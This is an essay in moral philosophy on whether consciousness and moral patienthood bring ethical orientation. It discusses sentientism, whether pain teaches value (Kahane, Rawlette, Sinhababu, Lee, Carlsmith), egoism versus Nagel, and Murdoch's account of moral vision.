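# Consciousness and Ethical Orientation: Does Being a Moral Patient Bring Moral Understanding With It?

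## Moral patients, moral agents and degrees of consciousness

Philosophers use the term "moral patient" for a being that matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a patient. Someone who shakes or starves it wrongs the baby itself as well as its parents. If the baby scratches its sister's eye, however, it isn't to blame, because it cannot weigh what it does against any standard of right and wrong.

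The most common view among philosophers today is that a newborn is a moral patient because it has experiences, or because some of its experiences feel good or bad. Philosophers disagree about whether this capacity also gives a being some grasp of morality or some concern for others. Some think that conscious experience, at least once it is clear and reflective enough, already orients a being towards ethics. Others regard moral concern as a separate capacity, which a being might lack entirely while feeling as much as anyone.

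The definition of a moral patient depends mainly on the phrase "for its own sake". Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, use the example of a person's wheelchair. It may matter a great deal, but only because of what it does for its owner, so a vandal who wrecks it wrongs the owner and not the chair. Moral patients are also said to have "moral status". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes that some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees.

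The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan, in *Moral Agents and Moral Patients*, draws the line between the two groups sharply. An agent, for Regan, can "bring impartial moral principles to bear" on a decision and then freely choose to follow them or not. A patient can do neither, and so can do nothing right or wrong, even when it causes someone's death. Beating a child is wrong although the child "can do no wrong", which makes the relation between agents and patients a one-way affair. (Regan keeps the word "patient" for beings that are not agents. On the wider usage adopted here, agents are normally patients too.)

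The distinction between moral patients and moral agents does not easily accommodate a four-year-old who sees a playmate crying and gives him her own biscuit. She could not state an impartial principle, and few people would hold her responsible if she had eaten the biscuit herself. Yet the other child's distress moved her to do something good. Mark Rowlands uses the term "moral subject" for a being that moral considerations move to act, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible, and he argues that some animals are moral subjects. If moral subjects exist, showing that a conscious being is not a moral agent is not enough to show that moral considerations cannot move it.

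### Noticing, understanding, caring, acting

The four-year-old has some ethical orientation, meaning a readiness to notice, understand, care about and act on what matters for others. The newborn apparently lacks it. These four elements are distinct, and Shepherd and Levy, in *Consciousness and Morality*, discuss several cases in which some are present without the others, although the cases come from debates about blame and moral perception.

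In an example from Angela Smith, a woman forgets to call a friend on her birthday. She knows why a call would matter, and would have made it if the date had crossed her mind. Smith still blames her, arguing that what we notice reflects what we value. Levy would excuse her because she had no access to the fact that made the omission significant. If Smith is right, noticing and caring are distinct but not independent, and a long record of not noticing is evidence of not caring.

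Huckleberry Finn is the opposite case. He helps Jim, a runaway slave, escape while believing that he morally ought to hand him over. Nomy Arpaly finds him praiseworthy. Huck evidently responds to something about Jim and acts on it, but he lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain the reason and apply it to new cases.

In Preston Werner's example, Norma, an ordinary adult, and Pathos, whose capacity for empathy is impaired, both watch some youths pour petrol over a cat. Werner argues that Norma's experience itself presents the act as bad, while Pathos's does not. Pathos could still know the rule against burning cats, and might even step in to enforce it, but he would do so without Norma's emotional reaction. Sceptics about moral perception reply that wrongness has no particular look, because a murder in an alley and a killing in self-defence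 may look the same to a passer-by. That objection counts against the idea that noticing alone could take the place of understanding, but it doesn't remove the difference between Norma and Pathos.

Acting can also fail by itself. A person can see that a neighbour needs help, know why it matters, feel sorry, and still do nothing. So anyone who claims that consciousness brings ethics with it has to say which of the four it brings. Even if conscious beings must notice suffering, it doesn't follow that they must do anything about it.

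### Kinds and degrees of consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, gives the example of a kitten chasing the dot of a laser pointer. There is something it is like to be the kitten, but not the pointer. Sentience is narrower, because a sentient being has experiences that feel good or bad, a quality philosophers call valence. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, observes that some writers use "sentience" for any consciousness and others only for the kind with valence.

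Access consciousness and self-consciousness are both defined without reference to feeling. Information is access-conscious, in Ned Block's sense, when it is available to a mind for reasoning, planning and controlling action. Self-consciousness is the capacity to think of oneself as oneself.

Access consciousness matters especially for the acting part of ethical orientation. Sleepwalkers have driven cars over long distances, which suggests that a good deal of skilled behaviour runs without consciousness of any kind. Shepherd and Levy set out Levy's explanation that such people rely on routines they learned while awake and aware. In his view, they cannot check a new action against their values and plans, because doing so requires information to be available across the whole mind. If he is right, a moral agent needs at least access consciousness.

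We could arrange conscious creatures on a ladder from low to high fidelity, meaning how rich, detailed and reflective their conscious lives are. The lowest rung is bare sensation, as in Shelly Kagan's imagined creature whose only experience is an occasional sensation of blue. Creatures higher up find some experiences painful or pleasant, and those above them can use what they experience to remember and plan. Those at the top can reflect on their experiences as their own. Peter Singer thinks this last step matters morally, because beings that are conscious but not self-conscious have no desires about their own future and so are closer to "receptacles for experiences of pleasure and pain".

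The ladder of degrees of consciousness is a convenience and may not match a single scale in nature. A machine could carry information about itself, and label it as being about itself, without feeling anything, so self-consciousness in the functional sense need not depend on sensation. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) think that present AI systems may already have some access consciousness, and they treat whether those systems experience anything as a separate question.

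An animal could also, at least in principle, have conscious perception without valenced experience. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) says he once suspected that insects perceive the world consciously but feel no pain. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues then found that bumblebees tolerate a hot feeder when its sugar solution is sufficiently better than the one at a cool feeder. Biologists treat this kind of trade-off as evidence of felt pain. Godfrey-Smith now thinks conscious perception without pain is less likely in insects, though still possible in some animals.

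Even the richness of experience can mean several things. A mantis shrimp has between 12 and 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell, while humans have three, and Levy remarks that for all anyone knows its visual experience is richer than ours. Joshua Shepherd compares a composer and a small child listening to the same piece by Debussy. The composer hears far more in it, but the child may play with a purity and intensity that the composer has lost. Anyone who calls one creature's consciousness "higher" than another's therefore has to specify in what respect. More self-reflection, for example, might conceivably make a creature kinder, but seeing more colours is unlikely to.

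### Three readings of the claim

With these terms in hand, the idea that consciousness brings ethics with it can mean quite different things.

On the universal reading, every conscious being has some ethical orientation, however faint. A single conscious creature with none would refute this claim. Kagan's blue-seeing creature, if possible, looks like a counterexample, and the newborn may be another. A defender could answer that these creatures have a rudimentary orientation, but would then have to say what it consists in. Otherwise, the claim would be impossible to test.

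On the threshold reading, ethical orientation necessarily comes once consciousness reaches a certain degree. Newborns and bees don't count against this claim, but a being with a rich, clear and reflective inner life and no concern for anyone else would. A defender could exclude such a being by counting concern for others as part of what "clear" or "reflective" consciousness means, but then the claim would be true by definition and we would learn nothing about consciousness from it. The defender must therefore describe the threshold without building ethics into it.

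The independence reading denies both, holding that no degree of consciousness guarantees ethical orientation. Someone who accepts it can still hold that consciousness is necessary for ethics, or that reflective creatures are on the whole kinder than unreflective ones. Chandaria and colleagues similarly consider consciousness and intelligence logically independent but possibly correlated in fact. Even a strong correlation between reflectiveness and kindness would not establish the threshold reading, because that reading is a claim about what must be true, and one clear exception would count against it.

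Each reading also has to be considered separately for each of the four parts of orientation. Reflective consciousness might, for example, guarantee that a being understands something of other minds without guaranteeing that it cares about them.

### From sentience to a right

The view that consciousness makes a being a moral patient is called sentientism. Its strict form, which Godfrey-Smith calls the Sentience Principle, holds that all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration. Sentientism began among utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham but has since spread beyond them. Christine Korsgaard, working from Kant, and Martha Nussbaum, working from a theory of justice, build their accounts of what we owe to animals around choice and striving, but both still restrict those accounts to animals that can feel.

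Sebo (2017), in *Agency and Moral Status*, sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. If a being is sentient, it has interests, which Sebo understands as motivational states that it has here and now.
2. If it has interests, others can harm it, since to harm a being is to frustrate its interests.
3. If others can harm it, moral agents have at least a prima facie duty not to do so, meaning a duty that holds unless something weightier overrides it.
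4. If moral agents have that duty, the being has a prima facie right against them that they not harm it.

In the newborn's case, the baby is hungry and wants milk, and a nurse who withholds it for no reason frustrates that want and so harms the baby. The nurse therefore has a duty to feed the baby, and the baby has a claim on the nurse. Ethical orientation enters this argument only at step three, and there it belongs to the nurse. The baby needs to have wants, but it does not need to know what a duty is or care about the nurse. If the argument works, it shows that the baby is a moral patient but leaves open whether the baby has, or will ever have, any concern for others.

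Shepherd and Levy question why having motivational states should be enough for a being to be harmed, let alone to have rights, and why we should think that only sentient beings have such states. The second doubt matters because Sebo argues only from sentience to a right. If something that felt nothing could have motivational states, steps two to four would imply that it had a right too, and sentience would be only one route to moral status.

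van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, considers a version that closes this gap by running through welfare. To have moral status is to have interests that count morally. Those are welfare interests, and sentience is both necessary and sufficient for having them. Each half of that last premise is in dispute. Achievement and knowledge look like things that could make a life go well, and a robot that beats the best human player at the board game Go seems to have some of both, so it is unclear why welfare should require feeling. On the other side, it is hard to see what could go well or badly for Kagan's creature, which feels something but nothing good or bad.

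Van der Deijl answers that second worry by arguing that a conscious being always has some level of welfare, even if that level is zero. He imagines Constanze, whose illness keeps her in a state where the good and bad in her experience cancel out exactly. If a cure existed, we would wrong her by withholding it, even though her consciousness is currently worth nothing to her. The case is persuasive for Constanze, a person with a treatable illness, but it less obviously applies to a creature whose welfare could never have been anything but zero.

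Sentientists also disagree about what kind of experience a being must be capable of to be a moral patient. Chalmers distinguishes consciousness sentientism, which accepts any capacity for experience, from affective sentientism, which requires experiences like pleasure or pain. He leans towards the first view and rejects the second, based on a thought experiment about "Vulcans" who think and perceive consciously but never feel good or bad. There is much wider agreement that the capacity for experiences like pleasure or pain is at least sufficient for being a moral patient, and Butlin and Lappas report that some philosophers call this view orthodoxy.

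### Is it consciousness that matters?

Some of the intuitive support for sentientism comes from cases of patients in a vegetative state. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her house. Her brain scans were indistinguishable from those of healthy volunteers given the same instructions. Many people concluded that she was conscious, and that patients like her had a higher moral status than people had supposed. But following an instruction requires holding and using information, which is access consciousness. The reaction therefore shows that people think consciousness matters, but not that they value feeling over thinking. Several philosophers hold that feeling is the wrong thing to value.

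In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), Peter Carruthers argued that for many animals there is no fact of the matter about whether they are phenomenally conscious, so we cannot decide how to treat them by asking whether they are. On this approach, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop and it continues. Carruthers thought that most of animal ethics could carry on as before.

Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, agrees about the indeterminacy and thinks its consequences are more far-reaching. He complains that philosophers treat sentience as a "magic bullet", a single property that sorts creatures into those that matter greatly and those that hardly do. His argument assumes materialism, the view that the mind is nothing over and above physical processes. If so, he reasons, consciousness is not what it seems to be from the inside, because it does not seem to be a physical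 process. The word "consciousness" must then refer to whatever brain process accompanies our introspective reports. Other species have processes that resemble ours in some ways and differ in others, and nothing settles how close the resemblance must be for the word to apply. We would have to decide more or less arbitrarily how to use it, and Kammerer argues that moral status should not depend on such a decision.

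Kammerer also questions whether we are justified in being certain that pain is bad. We feel certain because we only have to attend to our own pain to see that it is bad. But if introspection misleads us about what pain is, it is also an unreliable guide to pain's value. Kammerer concludes only that our certainty was never well founded, not that pain is harmless.

Kammerer grants that someone who rejects materialism can ignore all of this. The indeterminacy argument also needs the premise that moral status cannot be indeterminate, which he defends only briefly. The argument from justification assumes less, and to methodical doubters it seems harder to dismiss. The dispute continues. Leonard Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024) answered both arguments, and Kammerer replied within months.

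Levy reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about materialism. If phenomenal consciousness alone made a being inviolable, it would be wrong to sacrifice that being for the benefit of others. Since mice are almost certainly conscious, it would then be wrong to set traps around a grain store, even if many people depended on the grain and only a few mice would die. We cannot justify the traps by appealing to our richer experience, because we know so little about what it is like to be a mouse or a mantis shrimp. Levy suggests that access consciousness, together with the plans and concern for one's own future that it makes possible, can account for most of a being's moral value. He allows that feeling may be sufficient for some moral value but doubts that it is necessary. He has made the same case about insects, in which these other mental states are easier to establish than feeling.

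If these critics are right, a being is a moral patient because it has wants, or because it can plan and care how its life goes, and we would have to ask whether those capacities bring any concern for others. Patients would be closer to moral agents in one respect, since wanting and planning are part of what a moral agent does. Kammerer proposes a scale of desire that runs from the crude preferences of very simple organisms up to what Harry Frankfurt called caring, which means wanting a thing to thrive in its own way and wanting to go on wanting that. Caring about another being in this sense would be very close to the caring part of ethical orientation. But one can also care in this sense about a garden or a football club, and a creature might have elaborate plans that concern only itself.

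The simplest route from experience to ethics starts from the idea that a creature in pain learns, just by feeling it, that something is bad. If introspection is as unreliable as Kammerer believes, the argument from justification puts even this first step in doubt, before the question of other people's pain comes up.

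## Whether feeling pleasure and pain already teaches what is good and bad

In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, retells the story with pain. This Mary knows every physical fact about pain but has a rare condition that leaves her unable to feel it in her body. She works out a cure, takes it, and later burns her hand.

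Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone in Mary's position would gain normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what matters or of what there is reason to do. By finding out what pain is like, she would learn why it is bad and why people should not inflict it on each other. He directs this "normative knowledge argument" at internalists about practical reason, who hold that a person's reasons depend on her own desires and motives. Mary could have listed all her desires before the accident. If her reasons came only from those desires, it is hard to see how a burn could teach her anything about her reasons, as it seems to do.

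Internalists can reply that the burn gave Mary a new desire, for the pain to stop, and that this desire gave her a new reason. On their view, she could have predicted both from her textbooks, and she lacked only acquaintance with pain, which is knowing it by experiencing it directly rather than knowing truths about it.

Mørch's account of what Mary learns offers another way to resist Kahane, although Mørch doesn't use it that way and considers it compatible with Kahane's claim. On her account, Mary now understands why people in fact try to avoid pain. Mørch imagines a second woman, Maya, who has never felt pain or heard that people avoid it. From stepping on a nail once, Maya can predict that anyone who feels the same pain will try to escape it, unless they have some further reason not to. This is knowledge of psychology, and someone who thinks that nothing is really good or bad could accept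 all of it. A sceptic can therefore suggest that when Mary seems to learn why pain matters, she is really learning why people try to avoid it.

### Could agony feel just the same and be pleasant?

The internalist's reply assumes that a pain gives us reasons because we want it to stop. Many philosophers think that pain is bad because we dislike it, and they often cite frontal lobotomy patients, some of whom apparently feel the sensation of pain without minding it. Since these patients' state doesn't seem bad, the badness of pain appears to depend entirely on dislike. Subjectivists about value conclude that how pain feels has nothing to do with its badness.

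In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane accepts the evidence but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, because dislike can itself be something we feel. He distinguishes the sensation of pain, which he considers neutral, from suffering, which is having that sensation and disliking it. On his view, suffering is bad because of how it feels, even though the sensation alone is not bad.

Kahane's main argument concerns what he calls hedonic inversion. If suffering depended on a desire that need not affect experience, two people could have exactly the same experience while one was in excruciating pain and the other was enjoying herself. He thinks we cannot make sense of this. A subjectivist who ties suffering to such a desire would also have to accept that someone might suffer without knowing it, or wrongly believe she was suffering, since we are sometimes mistaken about what we want.

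He adds a case that is roughly the reverse of the lobotomy cases. A man with a brain lesion reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He wanted it to stop, but he could not describe its quality, intensity or exact location. He apparently felt the dislike without the usual sensation.

Kahane makes a good case that suffering is a matter of how things feel, but he has a harder time showing that it is objectively bad. If inversion is impossible, agony necessarily feels awful, but a sceptic about value can agree with that. Kahane supports the further claim by relying on the intuition that suffering is bad because of how it feels, which he finds stronger than any consideration against it.

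Rawlette (2016), in *The feeling of value*, needs no such further step, because she holds that goodness and badness are themselves felt qualities. For her, the pleasure of a hot bath is itself an instance of goodness, and the bather is directly aware of it. Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, reconstructs how we would acquire the concept of goodness on this view. A child notices a way of feeling that warm baths and biscuits have in common and forms a concept of it, just as she forms a concept of red from seeing red things. This is her concept of goodness. Later she mistakenly applies it to things outside anyone's experience, much as people suppose that redness, as they see it, is on the surface of a tomato.

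If Rawlette is right, a newborn encounters goodness at its first feed. But she also has to say that "this pleasure is not good in any way" contradicts itself, like "this bachelor is married". G. E. Moore objected to all such definitions of "good" because we can grant that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Someone who denies that there is anything good in a torturer's enjoyment may be wrong, but doesn't seem to have misunderstood the word "good".

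### Sinhababu's two arguments

Neil Sinhababu agrees with Rawlette that pleasure is goodness and with Moore that this isn't true by definition. He compares it to the discovery that water is H2O. In Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* he gives two arguments for hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good thing. (Pain, correspondingly, is the only bad one.) The reliability argument goes as follows:

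1. The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience to see what it is like, is a reliable source of the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable without true moral beliefs to start from.

It follows that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

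The first premise defines a process's reliability as the share of the beliefs it produces that are true, so a process that gets 954 of every 1,000 beliefs right is 95.4 per cent reliable. Sinhababu supports the third premise by pointing to how widely people disagree about morality. Many societies have thought genocide right, and when people contradict each other about an objective matter, at least one side is mistaken. The leading example in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* comes from the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as part of a happy ending. Any process that produces most of our moral beliefs must therefore produce many false ones. Evolution gives a second reason for doubt, since a moral belief can help people survive and have children without being true.

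Sinhababu argues that introspection avoids both objections. It produces very few moral beliefs, so widespread moral error doesn't count against it. A creature that couldn't tell what it was experiencing would have been bad at finding its way around, so natural selection would have favored reliable introspection. He suggests that people who believe sexual pleasure is bad get that belief from guilt or disgust rather than from attending to the pleasure.

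A hedonist needs the third premise, because otherwise friendship or knowledge might be good too. But whether feeling teaches us about value depends on the second premise, which Sinhababu defends by induction. When we attend to our experience, we correctly judge that sounds have volume and that lemon yellow is bright. He concludes that we should also trust introspection when it leads us to judge that pleasure is good. He compares this to Galileo's trust in his telescope, which had proved reliable for distant objects on earth before he turned it on Jupiter and found moons.

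The comparison is less helpful than it looks. Jupiter's moons were farther away than ships and towers, but they were still objects that reflect light. But the critics dispute whether goodness is a feature of experience, as volume is, or a judgement we make about experience.

Another difficulty is that Sinhababu thinks ordinary moral beliefs come from an unreliable emotional process, in which pleasant feelings lead us to judge things good. He says that when he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something nice, attends to the experience, and is convinced again. But on his account, a pleasant feeling would push him towards a favourable judgement anyway, so we would need some way to tell whether his renewed conviction came from reliable introspection or from the process he distrusts.

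His second argument, the universality argument, has a different structure:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please every possible moral perceiver.
2. Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes that perceiver's pleasure accurate.
3. Something makes pleasure accurate for every possible moral perceiver if and only if it is itself pleasure.

Sinhababu concludes in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* that pleasure is goodness. The paper defines a "moral perceiver" as any possible being that can have pleasant or unpleasant feelings and takes them to be about something objective. It treats pleasant feelings such as hope and delight, and unpleasant ones such as horror and guilt, as representations of the world, like sights and sounds. On this view, being delighted by a famine is a mistake, like seeing a triangle as a trapezoid.

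The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which relies on the idea that some representations are accurate because they resemble what they represent. A replica is accurate if it matches the original, and "vroom" is a good imitation of a car because it sounds like one. If I feel sad on behalf of a friend who is happy, my empathy misrepresents her. Sinhababu argues that the pleasure in hope is likewise accurate when the thing we hope for is also pleasure.

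But many representations don't resemble what they represent. Sinhababu agrees that yellow, as we experience it, is nothing like the surface of a lemon. If aliens saw lemons as purple, he would accept that they and we might both be seeing accurately. He refuses to say the same about moral feelings because he thinks moral truths must be the same for all beings. Likeness is the only natural standard he can find that gives everyone the same answer. So the premise assumes that a universal standard exists. Error theorists, who think that moral claims aim at objective truth but never achieve it, would deny that. Sinhababu regards their position as coherent but thinks his own explains the evidence more simply.

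He also uses each argument to defend the other. When critics say that introspection cannot detect moral value, he replies that, according to the universality argument, moral value is pleasure, which introspection can certainly detect. The reply is fair, but it means the reliability argument needs the claim about likeness to answer these critics.

### Feeling good and being good

Carlsmith objects to the view that our direct access to our own feelings gives us special knowledge of value. He grants for the sake of argument that we are directly acquainted with pleasure, then presents a dilemma.

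Non-naturalists hold that goodness is something over and above the natural world. Carlsmith counts feelings as part of the natural world, even if they are not physical, because facts about them concern how things are, not how they ought to be. On this view, feeling pleasure teaches us only more about how things are. If the extra property of goodness belonged to eating bricks instead, pleasure would feel exactly as it does now and we would still believe it was good. A non-naturalist could insist that introspection somehow detects this property too, but people with quite different values could claim a similar insight. Carlsmith imagines a physicist, Phoebe, who has refused in writing to enter a machine that would give her a more pleasant but illusory life. A neighbour kidnaps her and puts her in it. A witness who feels certain that this is wrong could claim special insight too.

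Naturalists, who hold that goodness is some part of the natural world, don't face that problem, but they have to find out which part it is. According to Carlsmith, this takes reflection on what "good" means or an investigation of what the word refers to, and feeling pleasure is neither of these. He thinks Rawlette's argument depends on her definition of goodness. If we accept that definition, we are acquainted with goodness whenever we feel pleasure, but we can't check whether the definition is correct by feeling pleasure.

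Carlsmith suspects that people on both sides of the dilemma slide from "pleasure feels good" to "pleasure is good". His imagined nihilist accepts the first as a description of an experience but sees no reason to believe the second.

Lee gives the best answer in *Metaethical Experientialism*, though he gives up much of what Carlsmith attacks. He claims that facts about what some experiences are like determine whether those experiences are bad. Anyone who knows what extreme pain is like, and who has the concept of badness, is therefore in a position to know that such pain is bad. Lee doesn't say that badness is the same thing as pain, that "pain is bad" is true by definition, or that pleasure is the only good. He compares his claim to the common view that facts about particles determine the facts about larger objects, even though the properties of larger objects aren't identical to properties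 of particles.

This gives him two replies. He doesn't have to explain, as the naturalist does, which natural property goodness is. And if how pain feels guarantees that it is bad, the value of experiences couldn't have been different while the experiences stayed the same, so part of the story about bricks describes something impossible.

Lee also considers the objection that pain might only seem bad. A person can experience red when nothing red is there. If pain represented badness in the same way, someone could be in pain without anything bad happening. Lee replies by asking us to imagine that a demon has deceived us all our lives, so that none of our experiences was of anything real. We would have been wrong about the red things we seemed to see, but our pains would have been just as bad.

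For readers who still have doubts, Lee recommends pressing a hand to a hot skillet for several seconds and asking whether anyone with that experience would be having a bad one. He admits that this may not persuade people who don't already agree with him, but he offers his view as a starting point and asks whether any argument forces us to abandon it. He lists Kammerer, who doubts introspection, among the few dissenters. Carlsmith has shown that being directly aware of a feeling isn't automatically the same as knowing its value, but he hasn't shown that such knowledge is impossible. Most of us are much surer that agony is bad than of any theory about how we know it. Lee's view gives hedonists little support, however, because it leaves room for friendship and knowledge to be good as well.

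### Pain without hurt, and minds without pleasure

Pain asymbolia is a neurological disorder in which people report feeling pain that doesn't hurt. They may describe a pinprick as painful yet show no wish to avoid it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* notes that the scientific literature describes many patients, not all of them with asymbolia, who say they feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Kahane thinks asymbolia is better evidence than lobotomy, because lobotomy patients may not be wholly indifferent to their pain.

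People with asymbolia feel pain but do not mind it. If the sensation of pain were bad in itself, they would still be in a bad state, and few philosophers believe that. Bradford (2020), in *The badness of pain*, counts asymbolia, along with pain that people enjoy, as a puzzle for the view that pain is bad because of how it feels. We can account for both cases by saying that the badness depends on the person's attitude, but Bradford thinks we then lose the straightforward explanation of why ordinary pain is bad.

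Kahane and Lee can each answer that the patients' experience as a whole is different from ours. Kahane says this directly about lobotomy patients, pointing out that nobody has given a reason to think their total experience matches that of someone who suffers. Lee uses "pain" only for experiences that hurt. Both answers preserve the idea that badness is something felt, but they make it harder to test. We have only the patients' reports, and if we count every report of indifference as a sign that the experience was different, no patient could be a counterexample.

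Colin Klein's explanation fits less comfortably with the idea that pain teaches value. *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* (2025) describes his view that pain is a command from the body that serves to protect it. What he calls painfulness is a second command, about the pain, that protects the person as an agent. The urgency of a pain depends on how far the person accepts the body's authority, so pain need not come with any particular emotion. His account of painfulness has drawn criticism. But if it is broadly right, and a person with asymbolia receives the command without feeling bound by it, then pain moves us because we already care what happens to our bodies. In that case, Mary could learn from her burn only because she already had this concern for herself.

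Chalmers's Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain, are a more extreme case than any patient. On Rawlette's view, they would have no experience from which to get the concept of goodness, much as Mary had no experience of red. Sinhababu's universality argument doesn't cover them, because they can't be pleased or displeased and so aren't moral perceivers. If Vulcans are possible, being conscious is not enough to learn about value in the way these philosophers describe, and a being must also be sentient.

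A Vulcan might nevertheless treat others well. A Vulcan doctor, for example, could notice how badly her patients want anaesthetics and think it important that people get what they need, without having the knowledge Mary gained from her burn. A torturer has that knowledge and uses it to choose his methods.

The Vulcans are also a problem for the view that all badness is felt. If Chalmers is right that they matter morally, and it would be wrong to kill one in the middle of a project, then the killing is bad partly for some reason other than a bad feeling, at least on the Vulcan's part. Sinhababu could dismiss this intuition, along with most others, as the product of an unreliable process. Lee can accept it, because he claims only that some bad things are bad because of how they feel.

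### From my pain to anyone's

Even if Mary learns from her burn that her pain is bad, she has felt only her own pain. Sinhababu thinks it is easy to get from there to the badness of other people's pain. If I find that my experience of lemon yellow is bright, I should conclude that anyone with exactly the same experience is having a bright one. Likewise, if my pleasure is good because of what it is like, then so is yours. Rawlette (2008), in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, adds that pursuing anything less than the greatest balance of good over bad experience for everyone would arbitrarily ignore some of these experiences.

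An egoist can agree that each person's pain is bad for that person and gives them a reason to end it. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, as opposed to agent-neutral reasons, which apply to anyone. The egoist treats all people alike in this respect, but denies that your toothache gives me a reason to do anything.

Thomas Nagel argues against this position in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He begins with a severe headache, which seems to him "not merely unpleasant, but a bad thing" that he has a reason to get rid of. It seems no less awful when he thinks about it from outside, as happening to one person among many, leaving aside the fact that he is that person. The headache is bad because of how it feels, regardless of who has it, so there is a reason to want it to end that doesn't depend on being the person in pain.

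To show how strange the alternative is, Nagel imagines two people in a hospital burn ward who both want morphine. One says he hopes they will both get some. The other, an egoist, can see why his neighbour wants morphine for himself, but not why the man should care whether anyone else gets it, unless the groaning bothers him.

The egoist can answer that Nagel has confused understanding a reason with having one. I can watch a game of chess and see that White has a reason to protect her queen, without having any reason to protect it myself. If my headache still seems awful when I consider it from outside, perhaps that is only because I still dislike it. Nagel replies, in effect, that the egoist must then take the same detached view of himself and believe that, apart from his own interest, it doesn't matter whether he burns. Nagel finds this very hard to accept, but he doesn't claim that the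 egoist contradicts himself. He admits that his own conclusion seems self-evident to him, so it is difficult to find anything more certain to support it.

An egoist who relies on introspection also has trouble explaining why he should care about his own future pain. He presumably thinks he has a reason to avoid a headache tomorrow, but he can't feel that headache now any more than he can feel mine. If I had reasons only from the pains I was directly aware of, I would end up with a stricter egoism that Carlsmith mentions in passing, on which a person at each moment should aim only at pleasure in that moment. The ordinary egoist will say that tomorrow's headache is different because it will be his. That may be true, but he didn't learn it from how headaches feel. So introspection gives no more support to caring only about one's own future than to caring about everyone's.

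Sinhababu discusses egoism more briefly. He considers whether each pleasure is accurate only about itself, which would lead to egoistic hedonism, and allows that this may even be the simpler standard. He rejects it because morality must be universal, but an egoist who never accepted that requirement has no reason to be troubled by this argument. Lee thinks that whatever is bad for an individual also makes the world worse, but he presents this as a separate opinion and takes no position on whether badness gives anyone a reason to act. Emad Atiq and Colin Marshall respond to egoism differently. They argue that someone who is indifferent to another's pain has not fully grasped that pain.

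### What a simple creature would learn

A bee or a newborn may feel pain without being able to follow any of these arguments. If Rawlette is right, it encounters badness every time something hurts it, but it need not know that pain is bad. Lee's claim is about those who already have the concept of badness, and introspection, as Sinhababu describes it, involves attending to an experience and forming a belief about it. Mary had spent years thinking about pain before she burned her hand. A creature without such concepts would hurt and pull away. It would be acting on what matters to it, but nothing in the experience described so far concerns anyone else.

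Even if the creature believed that its pain is bad, it would still need the idea that others feel pain too, a reason to side with Nagel against the egoist, and a desire that others not suffer. Sinhababu holds that moral beliefs never move anyone to act without the help of a desire, which is why people go on eating meat while believing that it is wrong. Kind people, he says, have a desire that others not suffer. Pain gives a creature a strong desire about its own state, but the creature may have no desire about how others feel.

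The universality argument doesn't supply the missing desire, because its conclusion is about what perceivers should hope for. Sinhababu says that no single set of things pleases all possible perceivers. On his account, someone who enjoys a stranger's misery has an inaccurate feeling. But she may be as vividly conscious as anyone else, and the argument doesn't imply that she will ever correct that feeling.

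Sinhababu's own example suggests that a being could feel goodness without caring about others. He imagines future botanists who modify plants to feel intense pleasure, and astronauts who cover lifeless planets with them. By his argument, these fields would contain an enormous amount of goodness, and everyone should hope for them. But the plants could feel this pleasure without hoping for anything or knowing that anyone else exists.

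## Whether moral goodness is a matter of seeing accurately

Iris Murdoch and John McDowell think a good person differs from a bad one mainly in how well she sees other people. They think someone who saw others well enough would not need a separate desire to treat them decently. On this view, moral capacity is a refinement of ordinary perception and thought. Sinhababu's plants feel intense pleasure but have no view of anything outside themselves. If Murdoch and McDowell are right, we cannot divide what the plants would need to be moral into information about other beings and a desire that those beings do well.

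Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) was a novelist and Oxford philosopher. According to Clarke's *Iris Murdoch* (2025), she identified goodness with the ability to see people as they are, rather than as we fear, expect or want them to be. Her best-known argument for this is a story about a mother-in-law, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* discusses at length.

### The mother-in-law

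Murdoch describes a woman, M, who finds her daughter-in-law, D, pert, rude and tiresomely juvenile, and feels that her son has married beneath him. M has good manners and never lets this show. In time, she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually D comes to seem refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than juvenile.

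Murdoch asks us to imagine that D has moved away or died, so M can't treat her any differently. M still seems to have done something morally worthwhile. Murdoch was arguing against philosophers such as Stuart Hampshire, who put action in the world at the centre of moral life. M's achievement is entirely in her mind, and it isn't even a decision about what to do.

M has no new information about D either. She describes the same memories in different words. "Juvenile" and "youthful" could both fit the same behaviour, and Murdoch stipulates that M's later view is the true one, though she recognises that it need not have been. Another mother-in-law, anxious to keep the peace, might talk herself into finding a cruel daughter-in-law "spirited".

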